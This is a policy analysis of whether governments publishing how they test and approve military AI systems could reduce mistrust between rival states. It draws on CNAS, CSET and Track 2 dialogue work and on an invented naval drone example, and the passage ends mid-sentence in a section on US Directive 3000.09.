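# Publishing government practices for testing and securing AI to reduce mistrust between states

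## Why a government would tell rivals how it tests AI

Practice disclosure means that a government publishes how it tests, approves or secures its artificial intelligence (AI) systems, rather than the systems themselves or their capabilities. A defense ministry might name the office that approves a new target-recognition program, list the trials the program must pass and explain who can stop it, while keeping the software and its accuracy secret. The readers of such documents are mostly domestic, including contractors, legislators and the ministry's own engineers. Since about 2019, a handful of American security scholars have argued that openness about testing could also make rival states less afraid of one another's AI.

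The quality of a military's test and evaluation (T&E), the work of finding out whether a system performs as required and how it fails, is much harder for outsiders to judge than the number or range of its missiles. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images and estimate a missile's range from its test flights. But two armed forces may fly drones that look identical, even though one spent two years testing them in bad weather and under jamming and the other held a single demonstration for a minister. A rival who cannot tell the drones apart has to guess, and militaries tend to guess pessimistically about each other, as Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania observed in *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, a January 2020 article for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A state that believes its rival is skipping tests to get a weapon into service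 first may decide that it has no time for its own tests.

### The race to the bottom

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of US policy on autonomous weapons, set out the full argument in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They start with the risks facing a single military. It may lose to a faster rival if it adopts a useful technology too slowly, but adopting it too early may mean relying on equipment that fails in war. When these risks conflict, they think, militaries arguably put safety second, partly because accidents are a routine part of military life, even in training.

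Machine learning makes the problem worse. A system trained on data can do well in the laboratory and then fail badly when conditions change. For some of the events that matter most, such as a nuclear attack, there are hardly any data to train on. So officials often do not know how reliable a system is, and the further testing needed to find out takes time.

Officials who believe that a rival is hurrying could "not unjustifiably" feel that they should hurry too, and the rival can reason the same way about them. Horowitz and Scharre treat this as a case of the security dilemma, where one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe and respond in kind. The result is a self-fulfilling prophecy in which each country deploys insufficiently tested systems for fear that others will deploy first. They call it a "race to the bottom" on safety and distinguish it from an arms race because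 it can happen without arsenals growing. Scharre returned to the distinction a few months later in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), where he argued that the mere perception of a race could lead nations to cut corners on testing. This can happen even if no country was cutting corners at the start.

The historical evidence for this argument is weaker than its logic. Horowitz and Scharre point to accidents with self-driving cars and airliner automation, where pressure to beat competitors to market seems to have made things worse, and to poison gas in the First World War, which competition "may have" hurried into use. They also cite Germany's decision in the Second World War to move money from proven technologies into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. But the companies were competing for customers, and the German case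 concerns a wartime gamble on immature weapons, not German beliefs about Allied testing. The cases make it plausible that competition erodes caution, but they do not isolate the effect of the particular fear that disclosing testing practices is meant to calm.

Horowitz has since made the counterargument. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he wrote that "militaries want their systems to work", and that a system with large safety flaws by definition does not. He considers the worry that nobody can fully validate AI in critical systems a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. The race to the bottom therefore requires a fairly specific period in which militaries are enthusiastic enough about an algorithm to deploy it while serious reliability problems remain unsolved. That period could end if fast technical progress fixes the problems, or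 if slow progress convinces militaries that the systems are not ready. Horowitz was writing about nuclear forces, where errors have the worst consequences, so militaries may be less cautious with a surveillance drone or a planning tool.

Recent American policy shows competition putting pressure on testing, though not quite as the theory describes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon office that independently oversees weapons trials. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025), he said the cut would save $300 million a year and cited the need to get systems to troops quickly. A year later Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the office had lost capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list, which cover weapons of every kind,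 not only AI. In January 2026 Hegseth had also signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (Department of War, 2026). He told commanders that "speed wins", named test and evaluation among the areas in which they must remove "blockers", and set up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute.

Hegseth gave the AI race, cost and speed as his reasons. He did not mention in the strategy how any rival tests its AI. Vice President JD Vance, quoted in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He feared China taking the lead. Neither man was reacting to Chinese carelessness, so it is unclear whether better news about Chinese testing would have changed their positions.

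### A measure short of arms control

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps, usually voluntary, by which states share information or communicate so that they are less likely to misread each other. The United States and the Soviet Union made the idea famous during the Cold War, and an early example was the 1963 hotline between their leaders. Scholars worried about military AI later borrowed the idea.

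Imbrie and Kania's *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (December 2019) was among the first papers to address this question. They feared that military powers would rush to deploy systems that were "unsafe, untested, or unreliable", and looked for measures that could correct misperceptions between the United States, China and Russia. Gupta (2020), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, lists their recommendations, which included shared standards for test and evaluation and the translation of each other's work. Imbrie and Kania also stated the main objection, that help with safety may let a competitor field reliable weapons sooner. They left for others the important question of how much different countries care about reliability when they field a weapon.

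In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) gave a different reason for dialogue. They argued that states find it hard to know how a new weapon changes the unwritten rules of war until it has seen combat, and that dialogue can help them learn this faster. They doubted that Cold War measures would succeed unless governments adapted them to present conditions.

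By 2021 the proposals were more concrete. Horowitz and Scharre sorted confidence-building measures into four kinds, following the scholar Marie-France Desjardins: information-sharing, inspections and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness. Openness about testing is a form of information-sharing. They also described several options for reducing the danger of shortened tests, which they offered for discussion without advocating them.

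The lightest measure is for leaders to state publicly that test and evaluation (T&E) matters. Horowitz and Scharre thought such statements would carry more weight alongside major spending on test institutions. They also argued that experiments and tests reveal accident risks and lead to more effective systems, in answer to the complaint that an emphasis on testing discourages experimentation. Governments could go further by publishing details of their T&E processes while withholding details of technical capabilities. Horowitz and Scharre's precedent for this was the legal weapons review, in which a state examines whether it can lawfully use a new weapon. The United States urges other countries to conduct stringent reviews but does not share its reviews of particular weapons. States could also promote common T&E standards, which like-minded governments might support even though nobody could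 enforce or verify them. Or they could sponsor joint civilian research on AI safety, much as American and Soviet scientists worked together on the Apollo-Soyuz space flight of 1975.

The drawback they took most seriously is that a rival that learns to test well ends up with better weapons. A government then has to weigh whether an adversary with reliable AI is more dangerous to it than one with AI that fails unpredictably. Their partial remedy was to publish only high-level information about bureaucratic process and withhold technical knowledge that would help an adversary run better tests. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) makes a similar distinction, rating talks on risk-management frameworks, or on the lessons of running a safety institute, as less likely to speed up Chinese AI than technical exchanges. But a rival also learns less about testing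 from a description of process than from a test plan. Horowitz had not found a way around this by 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* he hoped for an equivalent of permissive action links, the coded locks that guard nuclear weapons against unauthorized use and that the United States once offered to share, because they add safety without adding capability. He conceded that how this would work for AI "remains unclear from a technical perspective".

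All of this is more modest than arms control, in which states agree to give something up. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union renounced a whole class of missiles, whereas a government that publishes its testing rules keeps every weapon it has. Nor does publication amount to treaty verification, in which another party checks that a state keeps a commitment. Soviet inspectors went to American bases under the 1987 treaty to watch crews destroy missiles; a published test procedure brings no inspectors with it. (Engineers use "verification" for something else, the check that a system meets its specification, and a government may well describe that check in what it publishes.)

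Incident notification deals with a single event. For example, a navy might call its counterpart to explain that the drone that crossed a boundary last night had lost its radio link. Horowitz and Scharre propose an agreement on such incidents for autonomous systems, modeled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Practice disclosure covers routine procedures and takes place before anything has gone wrong. Companies also disclose some of their practices. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model, it usually publishes a "system card" that reports how the model did in tests. But a company can vouch only for its own product and procedures, so it cannot tell a foreign ministry what an army must do before putting that product into a weapon.

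### From publication to a rival's conduct

Publishing a document can ease the pressure that Horowitz and Scharre describe only if a series of other events follows, and each step depends on an assumption.

1. A government publishes. This assumes that it has a practice that would reassure a rival, and that it can describe the practice without giving away something more valuable.
2. The rival reads. This assumes that someone on the other side finds the document, translates it and gets it to the people who decide when weapons enter service.
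3. The rival believes. This assumes that readers have some means of telling a true account from a convenient one.
4. The rival revises its estimate of the danger. This assumes that poor testing was part of what alarmed it.
5. The rival changes its conduct. This assumes that it was shortening its own tests because of that alarm.

The second link may be harder than it sounds. In 2020, Imbrie and Kania noted in the CSET article that no single office in the US government seemed to track even the AI dialogues then under way with other powers. A foreign testing manual could easily get less attention than those meetings.

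Getting rivals to believe a published test procedure is harder, because a state can praise test and evaluation in public and neglect it in private, as Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge. They point out that under their proposed incidents agreement, other navies could watch how a drone behaves at sea and see whether its owner keeps the rules, even though they cannot read its code. Rivals cannot observe most testing this way. Unless something outside the text backs it up, a published procedure gives them little reason to believe it, since a state could publish it just as easily if it were false.

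A rival that believes what a government publishes may fear an accident, such as a drone mistaking a fishing boat for a warship, or fear losing the race to deploy a weapon. Evidence of careful testing helps with both. Rigorous testing makes accidents less likely, and it takes time, so a rival that learns of a mandatory year of trials knows it has roughly a year before the weapon arrives. But testing also makes the weapon better, and a general staff that mainly expects to face it in battle could worry more after reading the same evidence.

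The last link in the argument looks weakest. The American decisions of 2025 and 2026 suggest that a government can loosen its testing to save time and money without considering how its rival tests. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel" for the United States and China, with each country reducing risks for its own security "regardless of what the other does". If governments do behave this way, a rival's carelessness does less damage than the race-to-the-bottom argument implies, and publishing evidence of careful testing does less good. Even a government convinced by a rival's testing manual has a reason not to slow its own fielding of AI. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a country which restrains itself because it trusts others to follow a code of conduct is exposed if they cheat, and a country that relies on a rival's manual takes the same risk.

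If each of the four links after publication had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about 24 percent of the time. The 70 percent is invented, and the true figures surely differ from link to link and from rival to rival. Still, a one-in-four chance could be worth taking when the likely losses are small. This is roughly how Horowitz and Scharre see openness on T&E, though they think the likely gains are small too.

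They also mention two benefits that do not depend on the chain. Officials who want more thorough testing can point to a published commitment when colleagues press them to skip tests. Other militaries may also copy a procedure that looks sound. A rival that copies it has fewer accidents without having to trust anyone, and its weapons also work better.

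## What could be published, and what each disclosure reveals

A government that wants to reassure a rival about its AI testing can publish anything from the approving officer's title to a complete file of failed trials. The disclosure level is how much a publication reveals. A higher level gives the rival better grounds for judging whether the testing is sound, but also more information to use against the government in a war.

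The levels in this section draw on two lists of what states might release. The shorter list comes from a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California hosted for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. In the proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) suggest that states could share how they make sure their systems are safe instead of sharing information about the systems. The most revealing option, which they list first, is to share baseline tests and best practices. A state could also publish its policies for acquiring and approving AI-enabled systems, including minimum performance standards. Their model for this is the safety-integrity level, a graded reliability target that engineers set for safety-critical equipment. Naming the officials who approve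 worrying capabilities would reveal less, and they think that even defining which capabilities need extra approval could help. They cover these options in two paragraphs and do not work out what a rival could do with each item.

### The 2024 white paper

The longer list came out of a Track 2 dialogue, a discussion among academics, former officials and others who do not represent their governments. According to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed a white paper in December 2024 after nearly two years of discussion and revision. They wanted to see whether such a mixed group could agree on how to test weapons and related systems that rely heavily on AI. Participants in earlier meetings included former military, diplomatic and intelligence officials, lawyers and computer scientists, and some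 came from Russia.

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a May 2024 meeting that was probably part of the same process. The Americans hoped to finalize proposed standards for testing and evaluation there. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, recalled that the two sides had misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions. For example, an American might say "system" where a Chinese participant said "platform".

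The participants had also played out a scenario in which one country's weapon kills the other's pilot because of an algorithm's mistake. They soon saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner had already done a lot of work on safety standards and transparency. A former senior US official, who spoke to DefenseScoop anonymously, thought this had persuaded the Chinese side to go beyond general principles, though that is one American's account of Chinese thinking. The scenario still gives a reason to publish testing practices in peacetime, since a document released after the pilot's death would look like an excuse.

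An unsigned text, *AI MILITARY MODEL PRACTICES FOR TEVV* (TEVV is a longer name for T&E), sets out the 22 practices in full, lettered A to V. The first ten concern design and development. Testing should begin with the design and continue until the system retires, using data from conditions as close as possible to real use. Because militaries have few chances to collect data on enemy targets, they may have to add synthetic data. Testers should specify in advance when they will rely on simulation and how they will validate it. They should also find out whether human operators can really supervise the system under operational conditions, and make sure a legal weapons review is possible. Where a military system includes generative AI, testers must specify "negligible limits" for its errors in weapon control and critical decision support, and check that it stays within them.

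Five practices deal with deployment. Militaries should test the assembled system as well as its parts, and look for new hazards before moving it to a different setting. They should use red teams, groups assigned to attack a system or plan to find its weaknesses. They should also check that performance holds up in the field, and take special care with systems that keep learning after deployment, because these can end up operating in a state nobody has tested.

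The remaining seven practices cover standards, incidents and confidence-building. Governments should draw on civilian engineering standards, share lessons with each other and consider rules for investigating serious accidents. They should also consider a role for the United Nations and which practices could become binding. The experts want governments to follow the precautionary principle, treating disputed or unknown effects with caution, until they have more experience.

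Most of this is advice that a careful military might follow even if it had no rivals. Practice T is the one about publication. It opens with a plain recommendation that states "should publicly release aspects of their processes and approaches" to T&E. The list that follows is more hesitant. "Where possible given national security considerations", states "should consider" releasing:

- documentation standards, policy and doctrine for the design of AI-enabled military systems;
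- criteria for how rigorous testing must be, and for reducing risk in safety-critical components;
- criteria for judging how severe a potential accident would be;
- standards and procedures for legal review;
- processes for including AI risk in the overall assessment of a system, or of several systems working together.

A government could satisfy the opening recommendation by publishing very little, since "aspects" sets no minimum. The list is more demanding, but it covers only standards, criteria and processes. It does not include test results or require a state to name the systems it has tested. Practice G does deal with results, but the experts intended those for the commanders and civilian leaders responsible for a system. So these American and Chinese experts, who could not commit their governments, agreed on publishing the rules by which a state judges its tests, but not on publishing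 the results.

The accident criteria may be the most interesting item, because a government that publishes its severity scale shows its rival how it would rank an accident that killed the rival's pilot. The former official told DefenseScoop that neither China nor the United States would be likely to let the other investigate an accident involving its own military, and asked how one side could then trust the other to find the cause and keep the weapon out of the field until it had fixed the problem. Under Practice S, governments should consider standards for investigation and repair. That partly answers the question, but governments would still decide how much to disclose about any particular incident.

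### From an officer's title to a file of failures

Together, the two lists give five disclosure levels, none of which includes test results for a particular weapon. The sixth level is system cards with red-team findings, which Shoker and colleagues recommend elsewhere in the proceedings for the large general-purpose models used in defense. The seventh and last is an exchange between states of information from red teaming and model evaluations. An article in Lawfare proposes this, much as Washington and Moscow have shared data on missile launches since the Cold War.

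An invented example shows how the levels differ. A navy flies a patrol drone with an image recognizer, software that labels each vessel in the drone's images as military or civilian. A human operator reads the label and decides what to do. The most dangerous error is labeling a civilian vessel as military.

| Disclosure level | What the navy publishes about the drone |
|---|---|
| Approving authority | The head of the naval test directorate must sign before the recognizer enters service. |
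| Capabilities needing extra approval | A version that selects targets without an operator also needs the deputy minister's signature. |
| Policy and documentation standards | The file on each system must cover its training images, intended waters, known weaknesses and legal weapons review. |
| Rigor criteria | Trials must show with 95 percent confidence that the recognizer gives fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vessels a military label. |
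| Test procedures and baseline tests | How testers choose vessels, weather, camera angles and jamming, plus a standard set of images that any country can use. |
| Summary results | No false military labels in 2,995 trials. The recognizer found 94 percent of warships in clear weather and 71 percent in haze. |
| Full results and failures | Every image, the label it received, and the engineers' explanation of each error. |

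The order is approximate. A detailed list of capabilities that need extra approval could easily reveal more than a bland documentation standard.

The rival learns from the approving officer's title that somebody answers for the drone and whom to contact after an incident. It can also see whether that officer works for the office building the drone, and so has a reason to want it in service quickly. The rival's intelligence service gains one more person to watch or try to recruit, though it could probably have found the head of a test directorate anyway. The title also provides little reassurance, because an officer can sign a form without reading the test report.

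The rival can infer from the rule on extra approval which weapons the navy considers dangerous. If only the version that selects its own targets needs the deputy minister's approval, the rival can expect ordinary versions to reach the fleet sooner. It may also suspect that the navy is already working on the version that selects its own targets, since officials have little reason to write approval rules for weapons they never expect to own. Publishing the rule to reassure the rival could therefore cause some alarm.

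A documentation standard shows the rival which questions the navy's engineers have to answer. If the form has a space for known weaknesses, someone has to fill it in, although "none" may be an acceptable entry. The rival's spies can also use the standard to decide what to steal, because they now know that a file on the recognizer's weaknesses exists.

### What a rule for rigor reveals

The rule in the table tells the rival roughly how many trials the navy must run. Let p be the chance that the recognizer wrongly gives a civilian vessel a military label in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The navy wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse, with 95 percent confidence. It therefore needs a run of clean trials so long that a recognizer failing at exactly that rate would manage it no more than 5 percent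 of the time:

(1 − 0.001)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995 trials. If the recognizer fails once, the navy needs a total of about 4,742 trials to reach the same confidence. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the navy would need nearly 30,000 trials without a failure.

A rival that reads and believes this rule knows that the navy cannot field the drone after a single demonstration for a minister. It can also estimate how long the testing will take, since 2,995 trials at 50 a day take 60 days. If the rival feared that the drone would appear next week, it has some reason to be less worried.

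The rule is unusually safe to publish because it shows how strict the navy is about one kind of accident, but not how good the recognizer is. The navy could publish it before writing any of the software. Once the drone enters service, the rival can infer that the recognizer's error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 under the test conditions, but the true rate might be 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 300,000. The rule also covers only civilian vessels, so a recognizer that labeled every ship civilian, including the rival's destroyers, would pass with a perfect score. Passing therefore doesn't show whether the drone can find an enemy.

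The number of trials can mislead, though. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 2,995 frames in about 100 seconds. If each frame counted as a trial, the navy could meet the requirement by filming one fishing boat for less than two minutes, but those trials would not be independent. A contractor could also get around the rule by repeating the test. A recognizer with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of passing each time, so it would more likely than not pass at least once in 14 attempts. A careful reader would want the navy to define a trial and limit retests.

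Even a well-drafted rule of this kind covers only the conditions of the test. Suppose all the trials took place in clear weather, where the recognizer never fails, but in fog it labels 1 civilian vessel in 20 as military. If one civilian vessel in ten appears in fog, the failure rate in service is 1 in 200, five times the limit, even though the drone legitimately passed its test. To address this, the white paper calls for data from realistic conditions and new tests before each move to a different operational environment. The rival cannot tell from the confidence rule alone whether the navy follows either practice.

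A published criterion can also alarm people. The former official told DefenseScoop that during a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant, who may have been joking, proposed a "75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether he would accept a 25 percent risk of an accident, he asked what the loss would be, "One dead American?" By the same arithmetic, a navy would need just 11 clean trials to show a failure rate below 1 in 4. A government with a standard that loose would do better to tighten it before publishing it.

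### Procedures and results

The rival can learn from the test procedures whether those 2,995 trials included fog. This level of disclosure therefore reveals much more about how carefully the navy tests, but it is also much more useful to an attacker. If the navy describes trials at night, in rain and under jamming but none with disguised ships, the rival's officers may try putting a false deckhouse on a patrol boat. The part on deception is probably the riskiest to publish, because it shows which tricks the navy has thought of.

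A baseline test avoids some of this. It is a shared test, such as a standard set of ship photographs, that any country can run on its own recognizer, and it need not resemble the navy's secret trials. Shoker and colleagues note that some people imagine even adversaries developing baseline tests together, because they usually share the goal of making systems safe. But engineers can train a recognizer on the published photographs, which raises its score without improving its performance at sea.

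Summary results are the first level of disclosure that tells the rival about performance. If the rival reads that the drone finds 94 percent of warships in clear weather and 71 percent in haze, it will move its warships in haze. The navy could publish only the rate at which the drone mislabels civilian vessels as military, but that also reveals something about performance. Engineers can usually lower this rate by setting a higher threshold for labeling a vessel military, but the drone then misses more warships. A very low rate might therefore mean that the recognizer is excellent or that it misses many warships, and a rival with other evidence about the drone might work out which.

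Two Indian officers, Anand and Nagaich (2026), doubt that states will go this far. They distinguish measures that disclose capabilities from measures that show how a state would behave in a given situation. They think it may be "utopian" to expect hostile nations to declare what their AI can do, but they see measures about behavior as a definite possibility. The lower disclosure levels are closer to measures about behavior because they describe how a navy treats its own software. Test results reveal more about capability, and governments have a motive to distort them. Shoker and colleagues point out that adversaries may exaggerate or understate what their models can do, and that system cards are hard for outsiders to check.

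Publishing results regularly reveals more than publishing them once. Mark Daley, writing about the monitoring of large AI training runs in *Proving the Negative* (2026), warns that a series of harmless-looking totals could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that an adversary could combine them with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. In the same way, a navy that published the drone's scores every year would show its rival how fast the recognizer was improving and roughly when it would be able to recognize ships through the haze. Because the navy cannot take a publication back, it also has to consider what an adversary could infer from the same figures later, with better analytic tools.

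Full test results would give the rival the best evidence of the navy's care, including whether its engineers understood the drone's failures. They would also give the rival the most direct help in causing new ones. If the records show that striped hulls confused the recognizer, the rival can paint stripes on its ships. With thousands of images and the labels the recognizer gave them, the rival's engineers could train an imitation and practice fooling it before sending a ship to sea. Horowitz and Scharre, in their CNAS report, see many advantages in private communication between militaries, since each can send a message only to its intended audience. Sharing test results privately would keep them from other countries and the public, but the intended audience here is the state most likely to exploit them. The navy could reduce the danger by releasing only failures it had already corrected,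 or the records of a drone it had retired, but the rival would then learn less about how careful the navy is with its current drone.

### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states keep paying for weapons, even when an agreed limit could leave both sides better off, because the access needed to show that a state is complying can also help its enemy attack it. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but they point out that inspection can reveal cheating, so this fear alone doesn't explain why states refuse inspection.

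They build a model with two states. One could arm in secret. The other could respond with war or with weapons of its own, or the two could make a deal in which the first stays unarmed and receives better terms in their dispute. Let τ be the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt to arm that has not yet succeeded. To deter cheating, τ has to be large enough that

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

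λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, k is the cost of the attempt, and G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if the deal collapsed. S is the value the deal creates, which is the most the cheat can lose, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected penalty, given that the other state always detects a successful attempt and detects a failed one with probability τ. The right side is the expected gain minus the cost, so τ has to rise if cheating becomes more tempting.

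This gives a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, because openness can improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point that state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. The states can agree only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. For example, if it takes a 70 percent chance of detection to deter cheating, but anything above 50 percent would tempt the monitoring state to attack, no amount of inspection will work. Coe and Vaynman show that if openness did not weaken the monitored state militarily, the states could always find a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

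Their clearest historical case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. In their account, it did so because it feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was concealing weapons. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could monitor through espionage rather than inspections. Broader limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses.

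Publishing practices avoids part of this trade-off, because there is no ban to monitor and no inspector who might notice other things on a base. The navy chooses what to publish and can leave out the haze. But Coe and Vaynman treat voluntary reports as a form of openness in their model, and they warn that such reports may let readers infer things about what a state has left out.

Nor does the minimum disappear. A rival still needs enough information to change its mind about the drone, and a navy that publishes too little to be worth reading has kept its secrets without reassuring anyone. The title of an approving officer is safe to publish and probably falls short of what a worried admiral would need. A file of failures might satisfy the admiral, but the navy could hardly afford to release it. If some disclosure is both safe and informative, it is most likely a rigor criterion, perhaps with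 the parts of the test procedure that concern civilian vessels. Even then the rival needs some reason to think that the navy follows its own rule. (A government may be able to prove some claims about a system without exposing it.)

Daley, who applies the trade-off to AI, wants monitoring arrangements to have "filterability", meaning that the parties can separate the compliance claim from whatever else the data reveals. He considers it unproven that monitoring large computing clusters can achieve this against a hostile state. The confidence rule comes close to being filterable because it contains no data about the drone. Test results are much harder to filter because trial conditions tend to show where and against whom the navy expects to fight. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better technology may not help either, because a state can use information collected for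 monitoring to gain a military advantage.

The trade-off also affects some countries more than others. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state with a free press and civilian-owned facilities has fewer secrets close to what it discloses than one where the government controls the news and the military runs the sites. So the United States probably exposes less than China does by publishing the same testing rule. If China publishes less, that may be because openness would expose more, as well as, or instead of, because its testing is weaker, and an American analyst who treated silence as evidence of carelessness could easily be wrong.

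### Helping a rival test

Besides revealing something about the publisher's weapons, a disclosure may show a rival how to improve its own. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider four kinds of joint work and rate each for four risks: that it might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or create an opportunity for sabotage.

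| Area of cooperation | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Methods of verifying claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
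| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest to publish because they mostly record what everyone involved already knows. Evaluations are riskier, partly because a good evaluator has to get the best possible performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which is valuable in evaluations but also makes models better at many tasks. A precise test for a dangerous ability can also guide someone trying to build a system with that ability.

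The ratings fit the disclosure levels fairly well. Documentation standards and rigor criteria resemble protocols, while test procedures and results resemble evaluations. But the ratings are preliminary judgments about AI safety research, and the low rating for protocols depends on the parties being able to avoid subjects sensitive to national security, which is difficult with a naval drone. Bucknall and colleagues are also rating cooperation, where each side can ask for something in return. A government that publishes gives the same document to every reader without getting anything in return, although it avoids the risk that a partner will tamper with shared equipment.

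This disclosure is open to Imbrie and Kania's objection that help with safety may let a competitor field reliable military AI sooner. Suppose the rival copies the navy's procedure for trials in haze and discovers that its own recognizer misses a third of warships in those conditions. If the rival then collects more images and fixes the problem, the navy has helped improve a weapon that may one day look for the navy's own ships.

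Safety and performance are only partly separate. Shoker and colleagues describe them as different streams of research, so that states can work together on safety while holding back performance. In their example, a language model's knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, and its refusal to give details of bomb-building is a safety measure. But some techniques serve both purposes. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers, as a safety technique that also improves performance. For an image recognizer, the two largely coincide. Reducing how often a drone mistakes fishing boats for warships makes it both safer and less likely to waste missiles.

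A narrower and more convincing reply is that the help to a rival depends on what the navy publishes, and a rigor criterion reveals almost no method. The arithmetic behind the 2,995 trials is in statistics textbooks, and knowing the number does not show anyone how to build a recognizer that passes. Similarly, Bucknall and colleagues explain that the United States was able to share early permissive action links with the Soviet Union because the locks were simple enough to describe without compromising sensitive information about the weapons.

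Test procedures would help a rival more, but the navy can choose which ones to release. It could publish how it runs trials with fishing boats and ferries and keep secret how it tests against camouflaged warships. A rival that copied the published procedures would mainly get better at sparing civilians. It would also gain some military advantage, because with fewer false alarms its engineers could let the recognizer classify more vessels as military, and so find more warships. The navy would have to weigh that gain against the risk that the rival's drones might otherwise attack fishing boats off the navy's own coast.

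## What governments have published about testing military AI

None of the main public documents on military AI contains a limit like the invented navy's 1 false label in 1,000. The United States and Britain have published who approves military AI systems and what kinds of tests the systems need, but with almost no numbers. NATO has published principles. China has sent other governments papers calling for reliable and controllable military AI, but has published very little about how its own forces test it.

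The American rules on autonomous weapons are the most detailed. They are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed the first version in November 2012, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Both scholars who made the case for publishing T&E processes have worked on this directive, the best-known published example. Scharre led the drafting of the first version. Horowitz was the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

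The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if an operator can switch it on and leave it to choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds need testing, but only autonomous weapons need approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials, and some autonomous weapons are exempt. The main exemptions are for supervised systems that defend ships, bases or unmanned vehicles, for example by shooting down incoming missiles. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed platforms. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it also does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

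### A drone's route through the Pentagon

Suppose the patrol drone described earlier belonged to the US Navy. An unarmed version would fall outside the directive, even if officers used its labels to aim another ship's missiles. CSIS's 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. If the drone carried a missile and an operator chose each target, it would be semi-autonomous and would need tests but no senior approval. If the drone chose the vessels itself, it would need the full review.

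The category depends on both what the drone can do and how the Navy intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out an entire mission by themselves, although their operators reportedly still make the final decision to attack. A rival that captured one could not tell from the hardware which rules the Americans had applied to it.

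The Navy must send its request to the under secretary for policy before formal development, which for a major program begins at Milestone B, the Pentagon's decision to start full-scale engineering of the weapon. A working group with members from the research, acquisition, legal, AI and operational test offices, and from the Joint Staff, supports the review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the request. They must confirm, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, in this case fishing boats and ferries, and that the drone will break off or ask an operator if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. At this stage the Navy needs only a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

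The Navy does most of the testing itself. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental tests, which are used to find faults while engineers are still changing the design. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who runs the independent office that Hegseth cut, oversees the standards for operational tests, which are done under realistic conditions. The director must approve the operational test plan only if the drone is a major program or is on the office's oversight list. A cheap drone could easily be neither, and the Navy would still have to test it, but without outside approval of the plan.

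The tests have to cover:

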